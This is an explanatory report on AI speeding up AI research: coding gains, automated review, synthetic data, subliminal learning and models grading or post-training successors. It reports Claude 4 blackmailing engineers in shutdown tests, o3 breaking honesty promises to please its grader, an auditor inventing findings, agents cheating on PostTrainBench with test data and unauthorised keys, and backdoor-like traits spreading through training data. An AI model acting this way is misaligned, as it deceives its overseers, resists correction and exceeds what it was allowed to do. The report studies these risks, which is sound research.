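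METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time per task and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were increasingly missing from the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

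A METR researcher used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven METR staff would have taken an engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13 (METR, 2026). The records cover only tasks that staff chose to give to the agent, so these estimates don't show how much time AI saved across their whole job.

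AI can also save time without adding as much value. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needs one. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

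A study by Demirer and colleagues found that programmers created or edited almost 300% more files but submitted only 150% more work for review and put out only 30% more full software releases, according to a summary quoted by the economist Brad DeLong in *Programmer "Productivity"*. Much of the gain in writing code apparently disappeared before anything reached a user.

### What an eightfold rise in code implies

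Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out the gain from Anthropic's code figure instead of from people's impressions. Suppose a researcher's output depends on code, *C*, and on everything else they do, *N*, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. A standard formula in economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, combines them as

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1−β)

where β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. If code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa takes β to be one half, which gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

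The formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, but the two might instead be more like left and right shoes, where extra code is nearly useless without extra thinking, or more like butter and margarine, where one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low for shoes and high for butter and margarine. Kwa found that changing the elasticity makes surprisingly little difference.

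| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (closer to shoes) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 (closer to margarine) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

In the first row, coding has become so fast that researchers spend most of their day on other things, and much of the gain comes from that other work. In the last row, coding has sped up much less, but researchers now spend almost all their time on it. Either scenario could produce eight times as much code, and in both, researchers get nearly three times as much done. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times.

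These estimates assume that a line of code from 2026 is worth as much as one from 2024. In METR's first trial, developers seem to have written more lines per task when they could use AI, with a very uncertain central estimate of 1.83 times as many. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a rise of about 4.4 times, and the simple formula then gives a 2.1-fold gain in output. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa mentions METR colleagues who redid a project's entire statistical analysis just to check one result. If AI code were one and a half times as wordy and half of it were nearly worthless, the eightfold rise would shrink to 2.7 times and the gain in output to about 1.6 times.

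Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the argument. The argument's weakest assumption is probably that people divide their time sensibly. Writing code with an agent can be fun, and developers in the first trial kept using AI while it slowed them down. Still, it would take a lot of padding and wasted effort to cancel out an eightfold rise. Coding agents had probably made Anthropic's researchers substantially more productive by mid-2026, by a factor closer to two than to eight.

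AI progress also depends on chips and ideas, so none of these figures measures its speed. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

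### Who reads the code

More code also means more to read, whether or not it is useful. Suppose that in 2024 each engineer on a team merged 100 lines a day and spent an hour reading colleagues' changes, so each line got 36 seconds. If each engineer now merges 800 lines a day and still spends an hour reading, each line gets 4.5 seconds. Giving every line 36 seconds would take eight hours, a whole working day.

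The team could decide that only a quarter of the code is critical and read just that. They would then spend 18 seconds on each critical line, half as long as before, and no human would read the other 600 lines.

Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. Customers told the company in March that many of their pull requests were being skimmed instead of read carefully. Anthropic responded by introducing automated review, after which the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The automated reviewer reported problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 each. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong, though an engineer in a hurry might not mark a false alarm.

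It's harder to know what the reviewer misses. When Anthropic ran it over old code changes, it caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition to human review. It is much less reassuring as a replacement, since it would still have missed the other two thirds. Anthropic presents the result as Claude catching its engineers' mistakes, so it may not show how well Claude catches mistakes made by Claude. A writer and a reviewer built on the same model could make the same mistake, just as two related compilers could contain the same trap.

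Anthropic gradually handed review of the outer layers of Claude Code to an automated reviewer. Wu told Willison that people reviewed everything at first, and that over more than six months the team identified files where the automated reviewer was catching every issue. The team then stopped reading changes to those files. After an incident, they add the change that caused it to a set of test cases, which any new version of the reviewer has to handle at least as well as the old one.

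This resembles the way aviation engineers qualify a tool, and it can satisfy the third condition. But the evidence gets weaker once engineers stop reviewing those files, because they then learn about bugs Claude missed mainly when something breaks. An occasional human review of randomly chosen changes would help, and would take far less work than reading everything.

The first condition is closer to being met. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People can also specify a task without describing it in writing. Anthropic used Claude to rewrite Bun, the program that runs Claude Code, in a different programming language. Shihipar pointed out that the old code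 served as the specification, and may have been the only complete one, since nobody knows every branch of a large program. A good set of tests could show whether the new version behaved like the old one.

Training code is harder to check in this way. Tests can show that a training program reads the right files, computes the penalty correctly and restarts after a failure, but not how the finished model will behave. An engineer who read every line wouldn't know either, because much of the model's behaviour comes from the data.

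## Models producing the data that other models learn from

Models now write some of the data that shapes a new model's behaviour. In experiments since 2025, models have passed traits to other models through text with no visible sign of those traits, so people who check the data by reading it could miss them.

### Three ways to make training data with a model

*Self-Instruct* (2022) describes an early method for producing post-training data. People first write a pool of 175 example tasks, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). A model that has only been pretrained then writes more tasks and answers them. Software removes poor or repetitive tasks and adds the rest to the pool, and the cycle repeats. Finally, the same model trains on the pool. Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers, was made with this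 method, except that a stronger OpenAI model wrote the answers.

Alpaca is therefore also an example of distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). In the simplest version, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, with the same penalty as in pretraining. A richer version uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use several forms of this loss. One of them, at each position in the text, is

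*L* = Σ *p*_T(*v*) × [log *p*_T(*v*) − log *p*_S(*v*)]

Here *v* is a possible next token, *p*_T(*v*) is the teacher's probability for it and *p*_S(*v*) is the student's. The bracket measures how far the student's probability falls short of the teacher's. Multiplying by *p*_T(*v*) gives more weight to tokens with a high teacher probability, and Σ adds up the terms for all tokens. Suppose the teacher gives "mat", "sofa" and "roof" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three terms are about 0.236, −0.081 and −0.069, so the loss is about 0.085. The loss would be zero if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's.

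In on-policy distillation, a student model generates the text and a teacher model supplies its probabilities for each next token. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training more than ten teachers, each specialised in a different area, and using this method to combine their skills in one model.

The third way is to generate many solutions and keep those that a checker accepts. If a model makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 maths problems and 3,000 of the 8,000 solutions reach the right answer, those 3,000 become training data. A checker that tests only the final answer will also keep solutions that reached it by luck. Some checks are exact. For example, the pipeline in *It's All Training* (2026) takes about 3,000 maths problems, changes the numbers in them and recalculates the answers. Where no exact check exists, developers often use another model as the judge, as they do when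 grading answers during training.

### How much of the data is synthetic

Developers who publish figures on synthetic data count different things. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for their models: about 6.5 trillion of web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up about 40%, but the published figure counts tokens generated, not tokens used.

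Much of this synthetic text is real documents that a model has rephrased, for instance by turning a web page into questions and answers. So if 40% of the tokens are synthetic, models may have invented less than 40% of the content.

Nemotron 3 Ultra trained on 20 trillion tokens. Web text, the largest category, made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion and 38% of the last 5 trillion. These percentages don't give the synthetic share, because NVIDIA counts real pages and synthetic versions together as web text, and some other categories also contain synthetic text. Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, generated several of the smaller data sets, so Nemotron learned partly from another company's models. When NVIDIA added one of these sets, which contains questions about facts from Wikipedia, to the training of a smaller model, accuracy on a multiple-choice version of a factual test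 rose from 40% to 50%.

Four subsets labelled as synthetic code supply 20% of the tokens in the *dQwen3.5* (2026) training mixture, so at least 20% of the mixture is synthetic.

*It's All Training* describes models trained entirely on SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens that other models generated, based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A SYNTH model with 600 million weights scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two models of the same design that were trained on real text and then had some post-training. It did worse than a similar-sized Qwen model on tests where broad knowledge of the web helps. SYNTH also depends on human writing beyond Wikipedia, because the models that generated it had learned from human text.

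A large share of synthetic training data doesn't by itself make a model better or worse. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares three training runs of 10 billion tokens each, one on real web text, one on synthetic questions and answers made from the same documents, and one on both. The average test scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439, up from 0.373 before the runs. The developers chose the real text because it gave slightly better results on knowledge and mathematics.

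Disclosure also matters for regulation, since EU rules count the computation spent on making synthetic data towards a model's training total.

### Model collapse

A 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to the possibility that models would get steadily worse by learning from each other's output, which they called model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data. Suppose a phrase appears in one in every 1,000 human sentences. A model that has learned this exact frequency still has about a 37% chance of writing 1,000 sentences without the phrase. A successor trained only on those sentences may never use it. Over many generations, more of the rare material disappears.

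This example assumes that each generation's output replaces the human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that collapse did not occur when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data. However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reviews one theoretical result in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data, and suggests that they may need to add fresh real data in each generation.

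Developers have mostly avoided model collapse by keeping human text in the mix or basing synthetic text on real documents, and by filtering what the models write. The risk is still a reason to keep good human data, but it hasn't stopped synthetic data from improving models.

### Subliminal learning

Even a varied and accurate synthetic data set can pass on an unwanted trait. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates data unrelated to owls. A student model trained on the data then becomes more likely to name owls as its favourite animal.

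van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, then had it continue number sequences 30,000 times. A filter removed anything that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the remaining examples. A student that started as a copy of the same model, but never saw the instruction, trained on these numbers. A control student trained on numbers from a model with no such instruction.

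The experiment also covered politicians. When a Qwen teacher was told to love Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the effect varied a lot. Some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect. The effect was also generally weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers.

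Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain how this can happen. In simplified form, suppose that the teacher and student start with the same weights, θ, and a little training on the trait moves the teacher to θ + Δ. For any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by roughly *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If the loss is half the squared difference between their outputs, one training step of size η changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

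Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²

This can't be negative, because it is a positive number times a squared length. So if the teacher's outputs on that input have changed at all, imitating them moves the student partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait. This holds whether the input is a number sequence or a question about owls.

The theorem is about a small step from a shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that the student keeps moving in the same direction over a long training run. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this with small networks that had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's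 spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it identified 55% of digits correctly on average, when guessing would give about 10%. When the researchers removed the part of each training step that pointed towards recognising digits, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still matched the spare outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the student learned to recognise digits through that part of each step, at least in a small network.

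### Does the student need the same starting point?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen. Researchers later found that a shared starting point greatly strengthens the effect but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues used versions of Pythia, a family of small models, with different starting weights, a different order of training data, or both. The table shows the share of training runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and how much its probability of naming that animal typically rose in those runs.

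| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

These students trained on number sequences. With on-policy distillation, teacher-student pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage. But in that method the teacher's probabilities can cover animal names, even when no animal appears in the text. In a related test, removing these names from the loss greatly reduced the transfer.

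Researchers have also disagreed about whether the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains small matrices added to a model instead of changing all its weights. The rank of these matrices limits how many independent directions the change can take. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

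*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this result by choosing the best learning rate for each rank. The effect then weakened steadily as the rank increased. With about 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a student named cats as its favourite 87% of the time when trained with a rank-1 adapter, but 3% of the time when all its weights were trained. Training all the weights can also transfer a trait if there is much more data, and Tang and colleagues found such transfer in Pythia. The training method therefore matters a lot, but the effect is not just an artefact of LoRA.

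### Why subliminal learning makes checking harder

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that skills and worrying behaviour can pass from a teacher model to its student, just as a harmless love of owls can. A teacher trained to count letters did so correctly 95.2% of the time, and a student trained on its answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student trained only on numbers, yet it answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training and to none with male names. Students of a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

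Reading the data is unlikely to reveal such traits. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's numbers from the control numbers, it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Statistical analysis may help in some cases, though. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random numbers that appeared with the same frequencies. The random numbers produced 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in another model family.

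Testing the student works better than reading its data, but only if the testers use the right prompts. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. Nief and colleagues trained a student with Qwen's usual opening instruction. It mentioned wolves in about 50% of answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 13% with no instruction, close to the original model's 9%. A tester who didn't know about the French trigger might never notice it.

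This resembles Thompson's corrupted compiler, which passed on a trap that nobody could find in the source code. Developers can reduce the risk by recording which model wrote each data set, testing that model for unwanted traits and using a teacher model unrelated to the student. None of these is a complete defence. The researchers planted the traits deliberately and often looked for the settings that gave the strongest transfer, so their results don't show how often unwanted traits pass between commercial models by accident.

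### Teaching Claude with material that Claude wrote

Developers also use synthetic data to teach behaviour they want. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried to fix this by having Claude write scenarios similar to the tests. A model acting as a judge helped select about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. Training on these transcripts reduced misbehaviour in the tests from 22% to only 15%.

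The researchers then generated the answers with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. The answers now explained more of the ethical reasoning behind each choice, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. With more of this data, about 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%.

A set of only 3 million tokens worked just as well, although its scenarios were quite different. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. The pipeline has six steps:

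1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafts the user's request.
4. Claude reviews and improves the request, with guidance on quality.
5. The pipeline generates a first answer, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude compares the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

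Misbehaviour was 2% without step 4, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result, but 19% without step 6. So Claude's rewriting, guided by the constitution, accounted for most of the reduction in misbehaviour.

People chose most of the principles, but perhaps not all. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, although the two lead authors are people. People also decided what counted as misbehaviour, designed the pipeline and chose which results to trust. For instance, after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers therefore looked for training material that would carry over better to new situations.

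The advice data improved results on a broader set of tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. Subliminal learning is another reason for caution, because Claude Sonnet 4 helped write the data and the researchers trained the same model on it, so teacher and student shared a starting point.

### Which choices people still make

Reading all of SYNTH nonstop at 250 words a minute would take roughly 450 years. At that scale, people can choose how the text is generated but not each sentence.

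SYNTH's developers started with about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's volunteers had marked as especially important. After early tests revealed gaps, they added 8,698 more on law, medicine and chemistry. They used every section of the top 10,000 articles but only the introductions of the other 40,000. They also chose to have 20% of the questions about these articles lead to a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, because a model trained only on confident answers may learn to make things up. These choices affect what a model trained on SYNTH learns and how readily it expresses uncertainty.

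People also choose how to check the data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model translates English documents into twelve languages for training on Indian languages. Other steps check the translations and rewrite those that fall short. People review only a sample, which they use to improve the prompts and the checks. The developers also chose to devote 10% of the next stage of training to text in Indian languages, some of it written by people, because larger shares brought smaller additional gains.

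These choices can satisfy the first and fourth conditions for a tool, since people specify the task and decide what the data are for. The third condition is harder to meet, because a sample of documents can show whether the translations are accurate but not what else a student will learn from them. So people also need to choose the teacher carefully. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus misbehaved more often in their tests. They could choose on that basis only because they had already measured the trait they were worried about.

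## Models grading, tuning and speeding up their successors

A model can shape its successor without writing any of the training data, by scoring the successor's answers, choosing its training settings, or rewriting the training code to make it more efficient. People can check the model's work much better in some of these jobs than in others.

### Grading against written principles

The best-known method for using a model as a grader is Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. People wrote 16 short principles for each of two stages. In the first stage, a model corrects its own answers:

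1. The model answers a request meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi.
2. Software picks a principle at random, and the model criticises its answer in light of that principle.
3. The model rewrites the answer to fix the problem. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat several times.
4. A pretrained model trains on the revised answers.

The second stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback:

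1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each request.
2. A feedback model reads both, along with a randomly chosen principle, and gives a probability that each is the better one.
3. A third model, the reward model, learns from these verdicts to give any single answer a score.
4. The assistant trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward model as its grader.

The third step needs a way to turn comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the usual formula for the probability that A is better is

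*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points gives about 90%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Training compares *P* with the feedback model's own probability, *q*, using the penalty −[*q* log *P* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *P*)], which is smallest when *P* equals *q*. So if the feedback model is 90% confident in A, training pushes the reward model towards giving A a lead of about 2.2 points.

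People still made many of the decisions. They wrote the principles, chose the requests, had the software sample principles at random and picked the model that gave the feedback. They kept human labels for helpfulness and used AI labels only for harmlessness. When the feedback model reasoned before answering, its probabilities tended to be close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, which worked better.

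The first and fourth conditions therefore hold fairly well, although the feedback model has to interpret a few sentences of instructions across a huge number of cases. The third is harder to meet. People can compare a sample of the model's verdicts with their own, but the sample mostly covers ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, including odd answers that the feedback model overrates, much as the optimiser found struts that only looked strong.

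### When a model learns what its grader rewards

A model in training may also start to aim for whatever the grader scores highly, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts just like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by setting the grader and the developers against each other. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, generated thousands of documents about a fictional world, including memos, news articles and academic papers. In one version of this world, OpenAI's grader rewards one coding style and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other version, the preferences are swapped. One copy of the model trained on each version, and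 both copies then did the same coding tasks. If *R*₁ is how often a style appears when the grader is said to reward it, and *R*₂ is how often it appears when the grader is said to reward the opposite, the measure is

Δ = log[*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)] − log[*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)]

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers used this roundabout method because a capable model that reads about a grader's preference in a prompt may recognise a test and act accordingly. Documents about the grader alone don't work either, because a model could reasonably infer that users like whatever graders reward. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

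They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the results changed little.

Another test involved honesty. The model had promised to be honest with a supervisor, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

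| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On the log scale above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Before it trained on any documents, the late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time, so learning that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. But its honesty then depended on what it had learned about the grader. It often made this choice explicit in its written reasoning.

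This casts doubt on the fourth condition. Nobody gave o3 the aim of pleasing its grader, and in these tests it acted on that aim against its developers' wishes as described in the documents. The third condition is also in doubt, because a safety test is a kind of grader, and a reward-seeking model might pass it only to please the grader.

The result may not hold for every model. vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect. The project used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's project for a training course, on a different model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking and that the amount or kind of training matters.

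### Which traits spread during training

The second condition would be easier to meet if developers could predict which traits a training run will strengthen. On 3 December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as a way to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

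One such pressure may be the variety of the training tasks. A trick that helps with only one kind of task gets reinforced only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to describe how a trait can spread although nobody rewards it. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait is

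Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)

where *z* is the trait level of an answer and *w* is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident. Confident answers happen to be right more often, so a training step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, and the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 60%. The grader only scored correctness. In a small simulation with a fixed reward, traits that were correlated with the reward became more common, and traits with a negative correlation became rarer.

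The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to make such predictions before reinforcement learning starts. In each batch, a behaviour gets a push of

Δθ = *κη* × *π* × *Ā*

Here *π* is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, *Ā* is their advantage (how far they score above the average for the same prompt, in standardised units), and *κη* is a constant for the training recipe. A behaviour in 40% of attempts with an advantage of 0.1 gets twice the initial push of one in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 2. Beam's developers compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs and found that a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage under the reward together gave better predictions than starting frequency alone.

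This makes reinforcement learning more predictable, but only for behaviours that someone has thought to measure. A developer who tracks only honesty and politeness won't get a warning about other traits.

### When the grader is itself a model

The documents in the o3 experiment described an automated code grader. Using a model as the grader adds another problem, because a false report can fool it. Rosu and Wang (2026) give an example in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as an auditor to question other models and look for bad behaviour.

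The researchers first rewarded the auditor according to how concerning its findings were, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They then hid a specific behaviour in each target model and rewarded the auditor for finding it, but the auditor learned to state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target worked better. The researchers also had to include harmless targets in the training to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms. The final version scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely flagged a harmless model.

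Rosu and Wang could discover the cheating because they had planted the hidden behaviours themselves and so knew what a true report would contain. Such a check is often impossible when a model grades work that people can't assess, such as a long proof in an unfamiliar field. Developers can make the grading more reliable by adding a grader from an unrelated model family and regularly testing graders on cases with known answers, including cases designed to fool them.

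### From automated search to agents that train models

Automated tuning is much older than language models. Engineers have to choose settings for training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. They used to try every combination on a grid of values. In 2012, James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed that trying random combinations usually finds good settings faster, because only a few settings tend to matter and a grid search wastes runs varying the rest.

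Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google extended the idea in 2016 from settings to architecture, the arrangement of a network's layers. One neural network proposed designs for another, and they used reinforcement learning to reward it for designs that classified images accurately. In one experiment, the system trained 12,800 designs on 800 graphics processors. A model was already designing models, but people had defined the possible parts and the score. All four conditions held about as well as they do for the optimiser that designs brackets.

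Agents that do post-training have far more freedom. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a small pretrained model, a test on which to improve the model's score, one graphics processor and ten hours. The agents could use the internet and had to find data, choose a method and write the training code. They could not train on the test questions, alter the test or substitute another model.

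In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a pretrained version of Google's Gemma 3 better at programming. Gemma scored zero on a first check with 20 problems. Claude searched the web for a suitable dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions from the data, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The training hit a time limit after almost six hours. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, then fixed a missing-file error that had stopped the evaluation from running, and Gemma's score reached 28.7%. A last round of training with 30,000 examples raised it to 37.3%. The job took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

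The full benchmark combines four small models with seven tests, covering mathematics, science, programming, use of software tools, writing and health advice. Each test's weight is one divided by the gap in score between the official post-trained models and the same models without post-training. Competition mathematics, where the gap is 27.5 points, therefore counts about three times as much as tool use, where it is 83.5 points.

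In March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported newer results in November:

| Who did the post-training | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (pretrained models only) | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in March | 23.2% |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
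| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

The comparison leaves out newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2, so the best possible score is probably higher by now. Agents closed more than half of the remaining gap to the developers' models in eight months.

But the comparison with developers is uneven in both directions. The developers used far more computing power, often thousands of processor hours. The agents, however, train a separate specialist model for each test, while each developer's model has to do everything. This specialization is probably why agents can win on narrow tasks. For instance, an OpenAI agent raised one model's score on tool use to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's official version. A PostTrainBench score is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent could post-train a large commercial model.

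TrainExplorer's lead came from extra structure that people designed. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored over seven points higher in TrainExplorer than in Claude Code. A planning agent first selects possible methods from a library of more than 300 research papers. Other agents then propose a change, carry it out and analyse the result, altering only one part of the training at a time. In an experiment with one small model, the score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the planning and to 34.2% without the limit of one change at a time. That limit also makes the work easier to check, because a person can see which change produced a gain.

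Rank and colleagues found that agents sometimes cheated by training on test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training their own, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. The first condition fails in these cases, because the rules banned the first two acts and nobody had authorised the third. People rely on another model to detect banned data and substituted models, and the benchmark gives an offending run the score of the untrained model.

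Researchers have also begun training models to be better at training models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many practice tasks for this. *RSI-Prime* (2026) starts from records of agents running training experiments. Its pipeline discards runs that broke the rules or failed to improve the target model, then labels the individual decisions in the remaining runs as good or bad. A new model reads the whole record but learns to imitate only the good decisions. If this works well, the successor itself will be skilled at post-training and the skill won't depend on software that people write around it.

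### Making training cheaper

A kernel is a small program that carries out one mathematical operation on a chip. Training repeats a few operations an enormous number of times, so a slightly faster kernel can save a lot of money. A new kernel is also easy to check, because engineers can run it and the old one on the same inputs, compare the outputs and time both.

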